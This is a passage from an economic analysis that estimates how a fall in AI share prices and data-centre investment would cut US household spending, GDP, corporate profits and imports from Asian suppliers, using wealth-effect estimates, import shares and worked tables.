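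He also says that a dollar of housing wealth affects spending two or three times as much as a dollar of shares, but doesn't explain why. In *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, the Federal Reserve economists Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025) estimate that people spend just over 5 cents of each extra dollar of housing wealth and just over 1 cent of each extra dollar of shares. They calculate that almost half of the gap arises because richer people, who spend less of any extra dollar, own most of the shares. They suggest that the rest arises because selling costs differ between houses and shares, or because gains on one last longer than gains on the other.

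Not everyone agrees that housing matters more. Oxford Economics estimates 4 cents for shares and 2 cents for housing. Bigot and Espic found that house prices had no significant short-run effect on spending once they accounted for credit growth, which suggests that rising house prices increase spending mainly by letting owners borrow more.

Other estimates vary widely. In November 2025, Oxford Economics said that the effect for shares had risen from below 2 cents in 2010 to 5 cents, but by September 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4 cents. Pantheon Macroeconomics, another forecasting firm, estimated that households' holdings of the Magnificent Seven gained $3.8 trillion in 2025 and that this added 0.4 percentage points to consumption, according to Fortune (2026). That is a little over 2 cents per dollar. Insee (2026), from France's national statistics institute, gives by far the lowest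 estimate, with wealth effects contributing only 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2025, but it may have counted only the gains that it traced to AI.

| Source | Cents of yearly spending per dollar of shares |
|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues | just over 1 |
| Bivens | 2 |
| Pantheon, reported by Fortune | a little over 2 (implied) |
| Bigot and Espic, as Chinn reads them | 2.7 |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 |
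| Bernstein | 3 to 4 |
| Oxford Economics, September 2026 | 4 |

### Who owns the shares

US households owned a record $74 trillion of shares at the end of June 2026, according to Federal Reserve data that Peck and Phillips report. The figure includes shares owned through mutual funds, retirement accounts in which the saver bears any loss, and some life insurance. It had risen by nearly $11 trillion in three months, which was exceptionally fast. A loss of $10 trillion, as in the smaller case, would therefore return it to about its level at the end of March. A loss of $20 trillion would be about 27% of the total.

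Published figures for the share of household wealth that is in stocks range from 21% to nearly 40%, mostly because they count different things.

| Share of household wealth | What it seems to count | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Probably only shares that households own directly | Late 2025 | The Economist |
| 31% | Shares and mutual funds, partly estimated from the S&P 500 | November 2026 | Econbrowser |
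| 34% | Directly owned shares and mutual funds | June 2026 | Peck and Phillips |
| Nearly 40% | Probably also shares in pensions and unlisted companies | 2025 | Bigot and Espic |

The Economist doesn't define its 21%, but the number is about right for shares that people own in their own names. Adding mutual funds, which many Americans use to save for retirement, raises it to about a third. Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) gives a slightly lower percentage than Peck and Phillips because it estimates recent holdings from the level of the S&P 500. Bigot and Espic divide by gross wealth (wealth before subtracting debts), which is larger than net wealth, so their higher percentage must come from a broader count of shares. The broad measures are more useful for estimating the wealth effect, because falling share prices reduce the wealth of people who hold shares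 through retirement accounts as well as those who own them directly.

Shares matter more by any of these measures than they did in the dotcom boom. They made up 26% of household net worth in 2000 on Chinn's measure. They are now households' largest single asset, well ahead of housing, which accounts for about 18% of household wealth on the measure Peck and Phillips use.

Share ownership in the US has widened over four decades, according to *Has Broader Stock Market Participation Changed How Interest Rates Affect the Economy?* (Morelli, 2026). But most people who own shares don't own many. The richest 1% of households by wealth held 51% of shares and mutual funds in the second quarter of 2026, and the poorer half held less than 1%. The top fifth by income own almost 90%, according to a note by Mark Zandi, chief economist at the research firm Moody's, reported in *The richest 20% are the only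 ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026).

### Who does the spending

The people who own the shares also do much of the country's spending. Zandi calculates that the top fifth of households by income now account for 60% of consumer spending, up from 50% before the dotcom crash. In the year to March 2026, their spending rose by 4% after inflation, while everyone else's did not rise. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported his estimate that the top tenth alone accounted for 49.2% of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025.

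These estimates are probably too high. No one records what every household buys, so researchers have to infer it from income, saving and surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas subtracted taxes from each household's income, which gave high earners a smaller share because they pay more tax. It estimates that the top fifth accounted for 57% of spending between 2020 and mid-2025, up from 53% in the 1990s. J.P. Morgan Asset Management puts the share at nearly 40%, close to the figure from the government's survey of household spending. Rich households are thought to under-report their spending in that survey, so the true share is probably between the two estimates.

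These percentages show whether people with large shareholdings spend enough for a cutback to be plausible, and which businesses it would affect. They don't change the total loss of spending in the formula. If the top fifth account for 60% of spending, they spend about $13.5 trillion a year. In the larger case, they would bear about $18 trillion of the loss. If they spent 2.7 cents less for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by $486 billion, or 3.6%. For a household that spends $200,000 a year, that is a cut of about $7,000.

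### Do rich households cut back at all?

The main reason to expect a small wealth effect is that rich people can lose a lot of money without changing how they live. Someone with $50 million who loses $10 million can still afford the same house and restaurants.

Beach and colleagues tested this idea with quarterly data from 1989 onwards, estimating separately how national spending responded to the wealth of the top fifth of earners and to the wealth of everyone else. Spending rose by 0.8 cents for each extra dollar of wealth in the top fifth and by 7.5 cents for each extra dollar in the other four-fifths. The top fifth's share of wealth grew over the period, which would explain why the average response to all kinds of wealth, including houses, fell from 3.3 cents per dollar before 2012 to 2.7 cents afterwards. The same shift explains most of the weakness in consumer spending after the 2008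 recession, when households spent about 4.5% less than economists would once have expected from their income and wealth.

The Dallas Fed also found that between the 1990s and the early 2020s, the top fifth's share of wealth rose by ten percentage points and their share of income by six, but their share of consumption rose by only four. The consulting firm RSM concludes that the wealth effect from shares is "simultaneously too concentrated and too weak" to support poorer consumers. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, likewise argues that fears of a fragile consumption boom dependent on share prices are misplaced.

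The total effect would still matter even if the rich cut their spending very little. Suppose the top fifth of households own 90% of shares and cut their annual spending by 0.8 cents for each dollar they lose, while everyone else owns 10% and cuts spending by 7.5 cents. The average cut is about 1.5 cents per dollar, so a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by about $300 billion a year, or 0.9% of GDP. About half of that reduction would come from the households that own only a tenth of the shares.

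The 0.8-cent estimate is also open to doubt, because Beach and colleagues infer it from 119 quarters of national data, in which wealth, credit and expectations all moved together. In the 2000s, for example, the wealth of the bottom four-fifths rose along with house prices while lenders were making borrowing easy. Easier credit may have caused some of the spending that the model attributes to these households' wealth, which would make rich households' spending look less responsive to wealth by comparison. Beach and colleagues call their model simple and recommend checking the result with data on individual households.

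The comparison of counties is harder to reconcile with such a low figure. Rich households own most of the shares in every county, yet Chodorow-Reich and colleagues still found an average response of 3.2 cents. If the bottom four-fifths owned a tenth of the shares and responded by 7.5 cents, the top fifth would have to respond by about 2.7 cents to produce that average, more than three times what Beach and colleagues found. In research on how households respond to recessions, the Chicago Fed also found that falling wealth matters more for the spending of the wealthier half, while access to credit matters more for households with little wealth.

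High earners' recent spending boom came while their shares were soaring, but their incomes were growing too, and Zandi's figures don't show how much each contributed. The rise in withdrawals from investment accounts is more direct evidence that people spent their gains, although some may have moved the money into a house or a savings account.

The claim that rich households barely react is probably too strong. The county study deserves more weight than the national data because it isolates the effect of share prices much better. For a collapse, a reasonable estimate is that households would cut spending by 2 to 3.5 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, though nobody has ruled out a low estimate of a little over 1 cent.

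### Whether the effect is getting stronger

In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, the Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach (2026) conclude that consumption has become more responsive to the stock market, which seems to contradict Beach and colleagues. Mitra and Rapach combine data on how much wealth households have, how much of it is in shares, and how much households change their spending for each dollar change in the value of those shares. Bigot and Espic also find that the influence of wealth on consumption has grown since the early 1990s.

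Both findings can be right, because households may respond less to each dollar they lose and yet lose many more dollars when the market falls by a given percentage. In 2000 households owned shares worth roughly twice what they spent in a year. In June 2026 they owned $74 trillion of shares, 3.3 times their yearly spending of about $22.5 trillion. Chinn, citing Beach and colleagues, puts the cut in spending for each dollar lost at 3.4 cents in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019. On these figures, a 10% fall in share prices would have reduced spending by about 0.7% in 2000 and would reduce it by nearly 0.9% now.

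Mitra and Rapach count five falls of 25% or more in the S&P 500, their threshold for serious risk, since the mid-twentieth century. They argue that another is possible because prices are close to dotcom levels relative to long-run earnings, and because companies are spending so heavily on an unproven technology that a change in investors' mood could sharply lower prices. For falls of 25%, 35% and 50%, they project losses of consumption that are "sizable by historical standards" and large enough to matter for the business cycle.

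The table below gives a sense of how large such losses could be. It applies the basic formula to Mitra and Rapach's three scenarios, assuming that the whole $74 trillion falls in line with the S&P 500. The results are not Mitra and Rapach's own projection.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Household loss | Cut in spending at 2.7 cents | As a share of GDP | Range at 2 to 3.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $18.5 trillion | $500 billion | 1.5% | 1.1% to 2.0% |
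| 35% | $25.9 trillion | $700 billion | 2.1% | 1.6% to 2.7% |
| 50% | $37 trillion | $1 trillion | 3.0% | 2.2% to 3.9% |

Even the mildest of these scenarios would leave consumption 2.2% lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a large reduction, because consumption has rarely fallen over a full year since the Second World War. If AI share prices halved, that alone would produce the 25% fall, but the two larger falls would require other shares to drop as well.

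Allianz Trade, a credit insurer, similarly estimates that a 20% fall in share prices would reduce US consumption by 1% to 1.5% of GDP. With holdings of $74 trillion, this implies that spending would fall by 2.2 to 3.3 cents for each dollar of share wealth lost.

### What the two cases would cost

The estimated damage in each case varies considerably with the propensity to spend that is used. The lowest row uses 1.18 cents, which is RSM's reading of the estimate for shares in a chart by Beach and colleagues.

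| Cents per dollar | Smaller case: $10 trillion loss | Larger case: $20 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | $118 billion (0.4% of GDP) | $236 billion (0.7%) |
| 2 | $200 billion (0.6%) | $400 billion (1.2%) |
| 2.7 | $270 billion (0.8%) | $540 billion (1.6%) |
| 3.5 | $350 billion (1.1%) | $700 billion (2.1%) |

In the smaller case, lower household spending would cause a slowdown if households cut spending by up to about 3.3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lost. In the larger case, the cut would reach 1% of GDP at 1.7 cents per dollar, and at 3.5 cents it would be enough on its own to stop a normal year's growth.

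These figures cover only the first round of effects. Roughly a tenth of consumer spending goes on imports, so GDP falls by a little less than spending does. But when a restaurant loses customers, its waiters lose pay and spend less themselves, which makes the total loss larger. The Federal Reserve could lower interest rates to limit the damage.

The Economist's estimate, from November 2025, is almost the same as the larger case at 2.7 cents. The magazine calculated that a fall in shares on the scale of the dotcom crash would reduce households' net worth by 8% and their spending by 1.6% of GDP, enough to cause a recession in the weakening job market of the time. Household net worth was then about $175 trillion, so the estimate implies a loss of about $14 trillion and a spending cut of about 3.5 cents per dollar lost. The spending reaction is stronger than in the larger case, but the loss is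 smaller, partly because The Economist seems to have counted only directly owned shares. Including losses in mutual funds and retirement accounts would have made the loss considerably larger.

Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated more gloomily in October 2025 that a crash like the one in 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion and take 3.5 percentage points off consumption growth and about two points off GDP growth. Chinn, in Econbrowser's *What If?*, suspected that she had included shares owned by foreigners. He applied a 26% fall to the $51 trillion of shares that households owned and got a loss of about $13 trillion. If households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, consumption would fall by 1.9%, or about 1.3% of GDP. The loss of spending comes close to Gopinath's figure only if they cut 5 cents.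 Household shareholdings have since grown so much that a 27% fall would now cost households $20 trillion, excluding foreigners' losses.

The damage also depends on what share prices would have done without a collapse. If rising wealth supplied half of recent consumption growth, spending would slow even if share prices merely stopped rising. Consumption grew by 2.5% in the year to September 2026, so without the contribution from wealth it would have grown by about 1.25%. If the whole loss came within a year, the smaller loss, at 2.7 cents, would take off another 1.2% and leave consumption flat. In the larger case consumption would fall by a little over 1%. The slowdown would be more gradual than this, because households have probably not yet fully adjusted their spending to the large gains of spring 2026, and some of the increase would still be to come when prices fell.

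So far the losses are much smaller. In early November, Chinn estimated that a $3 trillion fall in wealth, about what households had lost in the previous week, would reduce yearly consumption by $80 billion, or less than 0.4%. He did not expect this to make GDP shrink, but he cautioned that disorderly markets would also create uncertainty, which discourages spending in ways the formula leaves out. By 4 December the S&P 500 was 6% to 7% below its October peak. If household holdings fell in line with it, Americans had lost about $5 trillion. At 2.7 cents per dollar lost, they would eventually spend about $135 billion a year less, or 0.4% of GDP.

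## How a cut in data-centre investment would reduce GDP

Halving data-centre investment would remove spending worth 1.3% of GDP, but US output would probably fall by only 0.3% to 0.6% because most of the equipment is imported. The loss from lower household spending would be much bigger, about 1.6% of GDP in the larger case.

### Why lower share prices would reduce investment

A fall in a company's share price doesn't reduce the cash it already has, but it makes new money harder to raise. In October 2026 Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion for AI infrastructure, including up to $60 billion from gradual share sales that might start in early 2027, according to Dow Jones' *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026). To raise $35 billion, a company must sell 50 million shares if the price is $700, but 100 million if it is $350. Selling more shares leaves existing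 shareholders with a smaller part of the company, which gives them more reason to object.

A low share price also makes borrowing more expensive, because it suggests that less shareholder money is left to absorb losses before lenders take any. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's total, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

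Until recently these companies could easily pay for data centres out of their own income. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft (the cash their businesses bring in minus capex) fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive. The four could roughly repeat the past year's spending without outside money, but they probably could not fund the increases they have planned.

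Companies also invest less when they expect to earn less. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) compare the cost of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips with what it could earn. The rack cost about $4.5 million, including its share of the building and power supply, plus $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies' list prices for renting one ranged from $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so a rack in constant use could pay for itself within a year.

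Suppose the rent fell to $1 million a year after a collapse. The owner would make $0.8 million a year after running costs, or $4.8 million over six years, the useful life Alphabet generally expects of its servers. That would barely cover the cost, even before interest, and few companies would order more racks. Rents could fall a long way because many customers are AI developers that pay partly with investors' money.

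Shareholders may press even a company with plenty of cash to spend less. In *Could an AI Spending Crunch Cause a Recession?*, written for the research firm Morningstar, Caldwell (2026) says investors have started to sour on some of the biggest AI spenders. Shareholders' influence varies by company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other shareholders can sell their shares but can't overrule him.

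Share prices and investment can also fall for the same reason, without one causing the other. Vicky Redwood, an adviser at the forecasting firm Capital Economics, calculates that AI companies' revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify their planned spending (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). She doubts it will grow that much, and expects share prices to fall before investment does because investors will anticipate the cut.

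### Why the cut might be slow

At the end of October, after more than three weeks of falling AI shares, the four companies that Fitzgerald follows still planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, almost the same as in July. Microsoft had lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were delivering data-centre capacity late. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. The worst of the sell-off came three weeks later, so these plans may have changed since.

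Contracts would keep companies spending much of the money. At the end of September, Alphabet had commitments to buy $924 billion of goods and services, more than four times its capex for 2026. Some of this is for energy and for equipment that Alphabet will resell, which is not investment by Alphabet. Companies can also sometimes pay to get out of a contract. Meta has promised to pay a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and to rent them from 2028 and 2029.

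Long construction times also delay a cut in investment, as Capital Economics points out in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Suppose a company has spent $600 million on a data centre that will cost $1 billion, and then learns that the finished building will be worth only $700 million. It would not have started the project had it known. But spending another $400 million will now get it a building worth $700 million, so it should finish.

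Redwood adds that hyperscalers will need to replace equipment as it wears out, and none wants to fall behind in a race whose winner may take most of the market. They could spread a cut in investment over several years.

Neoclouds are in a weaker position because they have no advertising or retail business to support them. Caldwell reports growing doubts about their financial viability. Strategists at Barclays, a British bank, are also wary of companies that need uninterrupted outside funding and of data-centre projects without power or permits, according to MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds, other pillars holding up the U.S. economy* (2026). Those projects would probably be cancelled first. Investment could therefore fall by 10% within a year, even if the hyperscalers kept to their plans. A 50% fall would require the hyperscalers to cut spending too, and would probably take two years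 or more unless investors and lenders abruptly refused to fund them.

### How much companies are spending

Furman's figure of $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, covers only spending in the United States. Ma reports that a handful of hyperscalers are expected to spend $800 billion in 2026, double the 2025 amount, and $1 trillion or more in 2027.

The two totals are close partly by coincidence. The hyperscalers' capex figure covers worldwide spending, and Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that only about half of global data-centre capacity is in the United States. It also includes land, which adds nothing to GDP because nobody produces it, and buildings that have little to do with AI, such as warehouses. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to Soto and colleagues. Furman's figure excludes land,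 warehouses and foreign data centres, but includes purchases by neoclouds and other companies.

Forecasts for later years are much higher. The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, estimates that US spending on AI infrastructure could total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63% of GDP a year, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

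### Why an imported server adds nothing to GDP

Statisticians can measure GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption is what households buy, and investment is mostly what companies spend on buildings, equipment and software. Exports are goods and services that Americans produce and foreigners buy. Consumption, investment and government spending include purchases of foreign goods, so statisticians subtract imports to make GDP cover only what people produce in the United States. The subtraction does not mean that imports do any harm.

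Suppose a cloud company buys a $100 server from a factory in Mexico:

- Investment rises by $100.
- Imports rise by $100, which the formula subtracts.
- GDP changes by $100 − $100 = $0.

If the company cancels the order, investment and imports both fall by $100, and GDP again stays the same. If the company would also have paid American electricians $25 to install the server, the whole project would have added $125 to investment and $100 to imports. Cancelling it would therefore leave GDP $25 lower than if it had gone ahead.

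An imported server may contain American work. If $40 of the $100 paid for the server goes to Nvidia for designing the chips, that $40 is US income and should appear in GDP as an export. Cancelling the order would then cost the United States $40, even though the server came from Mexico. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may miss some of this income. Where they do, a calculation based on imports alone will understate the loss.

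### What the two cases would cost

Furman's import share of 75% is an average of about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and only 10% for construction. He thinks, based on trade data, that the total could be higher. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* calls the import share "an open and important question", so the table also shows results for a share of 50%.

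| | Smaller case: 10% cut | Larger case: 50% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in spending | $84 billion | $420 billion |
| Loss of GDP if 75% goes on imports | $21 billion (0.06%) | $105 billion (0.3%) |
| Loss of GDP if 50% goes on imports | $42 billion (0.13%) | $210 billion (0.6%) |

The true import share is probably between the two. At Furman's rates, it would be 50% only if companies spent about half their investment on buildings. Alphabet recently spent 35% of its technical investment on data centres and 65% on the servers and networking equipment inside them, which would give an import share of a little over 60%. That may be too low, because some of the cooling and electrical equipment in the buildings is also imported. Redwood's estimate that a 10% fall in capex would take about 0.1% off GDP also lies between the two results for the smaller case.

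The loss also depends on what companies cut first. Cutting the whole $84 billion from construction would reduce GDP by about $76 billion, or 0.23%, while cutting it all from computers would reduce GDP by only $8 billion, or 0.03%. Companies build a data centre before they fill it with servers, so if they finished their current projects and started no new ones, construction would drop first. That would hurt the US economy early, while orders for foreign equipment continued. If companies instead left finished buildings half empty, foreign suppliers would lose sales first.

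Furman estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. The larger case removes the same amount, so it would in effect undo the whole boom. In his simulation, this extra spending has raised GDP by about 0.3%. That matches the simple calculation with a 75% import share, although his model also allows for higher interest rates and knock-on effects.

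The table leaves out these knock-on effects, such as lower spending by builders who lose their jobs. Menzie Chinn suggests in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that such effects might be small for computers, because US companies make few substitutes for the imported ones, but larger for data centres and power stations. If every dollar of lost US output led to the loss of another 50 cents, the larger case would reduce GDP by about 0.5% at a 75% import share and nearly 1% at 50%.

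GDP growth would slow even if companies merely stopped increasing their investment. Suppose investment stays at $840 billion next year instead of growing by 25% to $1,050 billion. Spending would be $210 billion lower than it would have been. If imports account for 75% of that difference, GDP would be about $50 billion, or 0.16%, lower. Counting the same lost growth in the larger case would raise the loss from 0.3% of GDP to nearly 0.5%.

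### Why AI seemed to supply nearly all growth

These losses look too small if AI investment has been keeping the economy going, as many commentators have said. The best-known figure comes from a calculation Furman posted in September 2025. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of GDP growth.

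Furman's arithmetic is right. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025). The two technology categories contributed about 1.5 percentage points of that, and everything else contributed about 0.1. If everything else had shrunk slightly, technology's share of growth would have been over 100%.

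Furman counted all company spending on equipment, including imported servers, as technology's contribution to growth, but left the matching subtraction for imports under "everything else". This made the rest of the economy look weaker than it was. If imports made up 1 of technology's 1.5 percentage points, moving the subtraction to technology would reduce its contribution to 0.5 points and raise the rest to 1.1. Technology's share of growth would then fall from 92% to about 31%.

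S&P Global calculated that data centres and related technology supplied 80% of the growth in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025. This measure leaves out trade, so it does not subtract imports, and S&P Global acknowledges that much of the hardware comes from abroad.

Most economists who subtract imports get much lower figures. Carpinelli and colleagues found that subtracting them reduced technology investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from over 1 percentage point to 0.3. They put the contribution at 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Over the three quarters, technology investment accounted for about a fifth of growth, and consumer spending contributed more in each quarter. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) estimated a contribution of about 0.3 points for the first half. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts AI investment's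 contribution at 0.4 points for 2025 as a whole.

Barclays is an exception. Subtracting imports lowered its estimate for the first half of 2025 only from about 1 percentage point to 0.8, according to a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

The estimates in the Federal Reserve note by Soto and colleagues vary considerably from quarter to quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports those for late 2025 and early 2026, which appear below with the others.

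| Source | Period | Points of growth before subtracting imports | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | over 1 | 0.3 |
| Barclays, in MEXC | First half of 2025 | about 1 | 0.8 |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | 0.73 |

Some of this variation is probably because equipment can enter the country in one quarter and go into a data centre in the next, so a full year is a better guide. James Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, calculated technology's share of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 in three ways. The share was 50% on the broadest definition, which includes medical instruments and photocopiers, 44% for computers and software, and 36% after he subtracted net imports. Knightley concludes in *How much is AI contributing to US economic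 growth?* (2026) that AI accounts for about a third of growth.

Chinn's figures are lower still. In the third quarter of 2026, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI-related investment added. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) found much the same for earlier quarters, apart from the second quarter of 2026. Chinn's method probably understates AI's contribution, because it leaves out data-centre construction, most of which is American work, and subtracts all imports of computers and chips, whereas Knightley first deducts US exports of the same goods from those imports. A reasonable estimate is that AI investment has recently supplied between a fifth and a third of US growth.

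Larger figures are still common. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to US growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). Caldwell attributes 1.1 points of the 2.3% growth in the first three quarters of 2026 to technology investment. Both figures are close to what Soto and colleagues found for early 2026 before subtracting imports.

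The 92% figure shows that growth in spending came from a very narrow part of the economy in early 2025. It doesn't show that the economy would have stalled without AI, and Furman never said so. He guessed that other industries might have made up about half of the lost growth, helped by lower interest rates and cheaper electricity. How much a collapse would reduce GDP depends on how much of the spending stops and how much of it pays for American work, which the 92% figure doesn't measure.

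### Where the rest of the loss would fall

In the larger case, with a 75% import share, foreign suppliers would lose $315 billion of orders a year, three times the direct loss to US output. AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, reported by Axios. The servers come largely from Mexico and Vietnam, but Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors inside them, and South Korea makes much of the memory.

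Even a mild slowdown in AI investment would hurt Taiwan and South Korea. Redwood expects this investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10% in 2028. She estimates that this would lower economic growth in 2027 by about 3 percentage points in Taiwan and 1 point in South Korea, with further losses in 2028.

Taiwan's growth could slow sharply because AI has made it so fast. In July, Academia Sinica (2026), Taiwan's national research academy, forecast growth of 10.16% this year, up from its December forecast of 3.71%. Growth would still be about 7% if it fell by 3 points. But exports equal about 60% of Taiwan's GDP, according to an interview in TaiwanPlus' *Could an AI Market Correction Threaten Taiwan's Growth?*, and a halving of US orders would do far more damage than the slowdown Redwood expects. South Korea is also exposed, since its exports were more than 60% higher in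 July than a year earlier (Fortune, 2026).

This damage would reduce US exports only slightly. Taiwan and South Korea together bought a little over $100 billion of American goods in 2024. If a slump led them to buy 10% less, US exports would fall by about $10 billion, or 0.03% of GDP.

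## What would happen to profits, jobs and tax receipts

A collapse would reduce reported profits much more than jobs in the AI industry. Nvidia alone could lose more than half its yearly profit, but the companies that develop AI, make chips and build data centres employ only about 1% of US workers. Most of the job losses would be in shops, restaurants and other businesses that depend on household spending.

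### How one company's spending becomes another's profit

When a hyperscaler buys $10 billion of chips, the chipmaker records its profit on the sale immediately. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and an operating profit (profit before interest and tax) of $77.5 billion, or 67 cents for each dollar of sales. At that rate it makes $6.7 billion on a $10 billion sale.

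The buyer has paid the whole $10 billion but doesn't subtract it all from that year's profit. It spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips, usually five or six, and accountants call each year's portion depreciation. Over five years, depreciation is $2 billion a year. In the first year, the two companies' combined profit rises by $4.7 billion. In each of the next four years, their combined profit is $2 billion lower than it would have been without the purchase, before counting whatever the buyer earns by using the chips.

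Total profits rise during a boom because suppliers' profits on new chips grow faster than the depreciation on old ones. In the example below, purchases double twice and then fall by half. It uses the same profit rate and five-year chip life as before, and still leaves out what buyers earn from the chips.

| Year | Chips bought | Chipmaker's profit | Buyers' depreciation | Effect on combined profits |
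|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $6.7 billion | $2 billion | +$4.7 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $13.4 billion | $6 billion | +$7.4 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion | $26.8 billion | $14 billion | +$12.8 billion |
| 4 | $20 billion | $13.4 billion | $18 billion | −$4.6 billion |
| 5 | $20 billion | $13.4 billion | $22 billion | −$8.6 billion |

In year 4, the chipmaker's profit halves immediately, but the buyers' depreciation keeps rising because they are still spreading the cost of the chips they bought at the peak. Buyers can cover this from their income if AI services are selling well, but they might not be able to after a collapse.

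Buyers may also have to write down their chips, which means recording a loss because the chips are worth less than their value in the accounts. At the end of year 4, that value would be $50 billion. If buyers expected to recover only half of it, they would report a $25 billion loss immediately and less depreciation afterwards. US accounting rules require a write-down only when the total income a company expects from an asset is less than the asset's value in the accounts, so optimistic managers can delay it.

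Depreciation and write-downs use no cash, and neither reduces GDP, which is calculated before subtracting depreciation. A hyperscaler that reports a large write-down can still pay its staff. The fall in suppliers' profits matters more because it is a loss of actual income.

Nvidia's income depends heavily on a few customers. Hyperscalers supplied $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue last quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If Nvidia's total sales halved while its profit margin on each chip and its running costs stayed the same, its operating profit would fall by 56%, to about $34 billion a quarter. Over a year, the drop would be about $174 billion, or roughly 4% of all US corporate profits.

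The loss could be larger because Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. That is about three years of its current spending on making its products. If customers cancelled orders, Nvidia might have to pay for parts it could not use.

This loss is already counted in the fall in share prices. Nvidia's shares would fall because investors expected the lower profits, and households that own them would cut their spending in response. The loss also overlaps with the fall in GDP from lower data-centre investment, since some of the money for each cancelled server would have gone to Nvidia.

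Nvidia's latest figures are also less certain than usual because weaknesses in its internal controls have delayed its quarterly accounts, according to *Nvidia is probing its ex-sales chief* (Gerut, 2026). Nvidia says it has found no resulting errors in its published accounts (*Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses*, Open Magazine, 5 December). The regulator's inquiry is at an early stage (*Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, AFP, 2026).

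### When a supplier pays its customers

Some of the money AI companies spend on chips comes from the chipmakers. In this arrangement, called circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products directly or through another company.

The best-known case involves Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The money would arrive in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, according to Fortune (2025). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI had also agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years from Oracle, which buys Nvidia chips to provide that power. Nvidia's money could therefore pass through OpenAI and Oracle and return to Nvidia as revenue.

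Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, which pays it all to Oracle, and Oracle spends $6 billion of it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia reports $6 billion of sales and about $4 billion of operating profit. It doesn't count the $10 billion as a cost, because it received OpenAI shares in return. Its profit has gone up even though it has paid out more cash than it has taken in. If OpenAI then ran into trouble, Nvidia would lose future sales and much of the value of its OpenAI shares at the same time.

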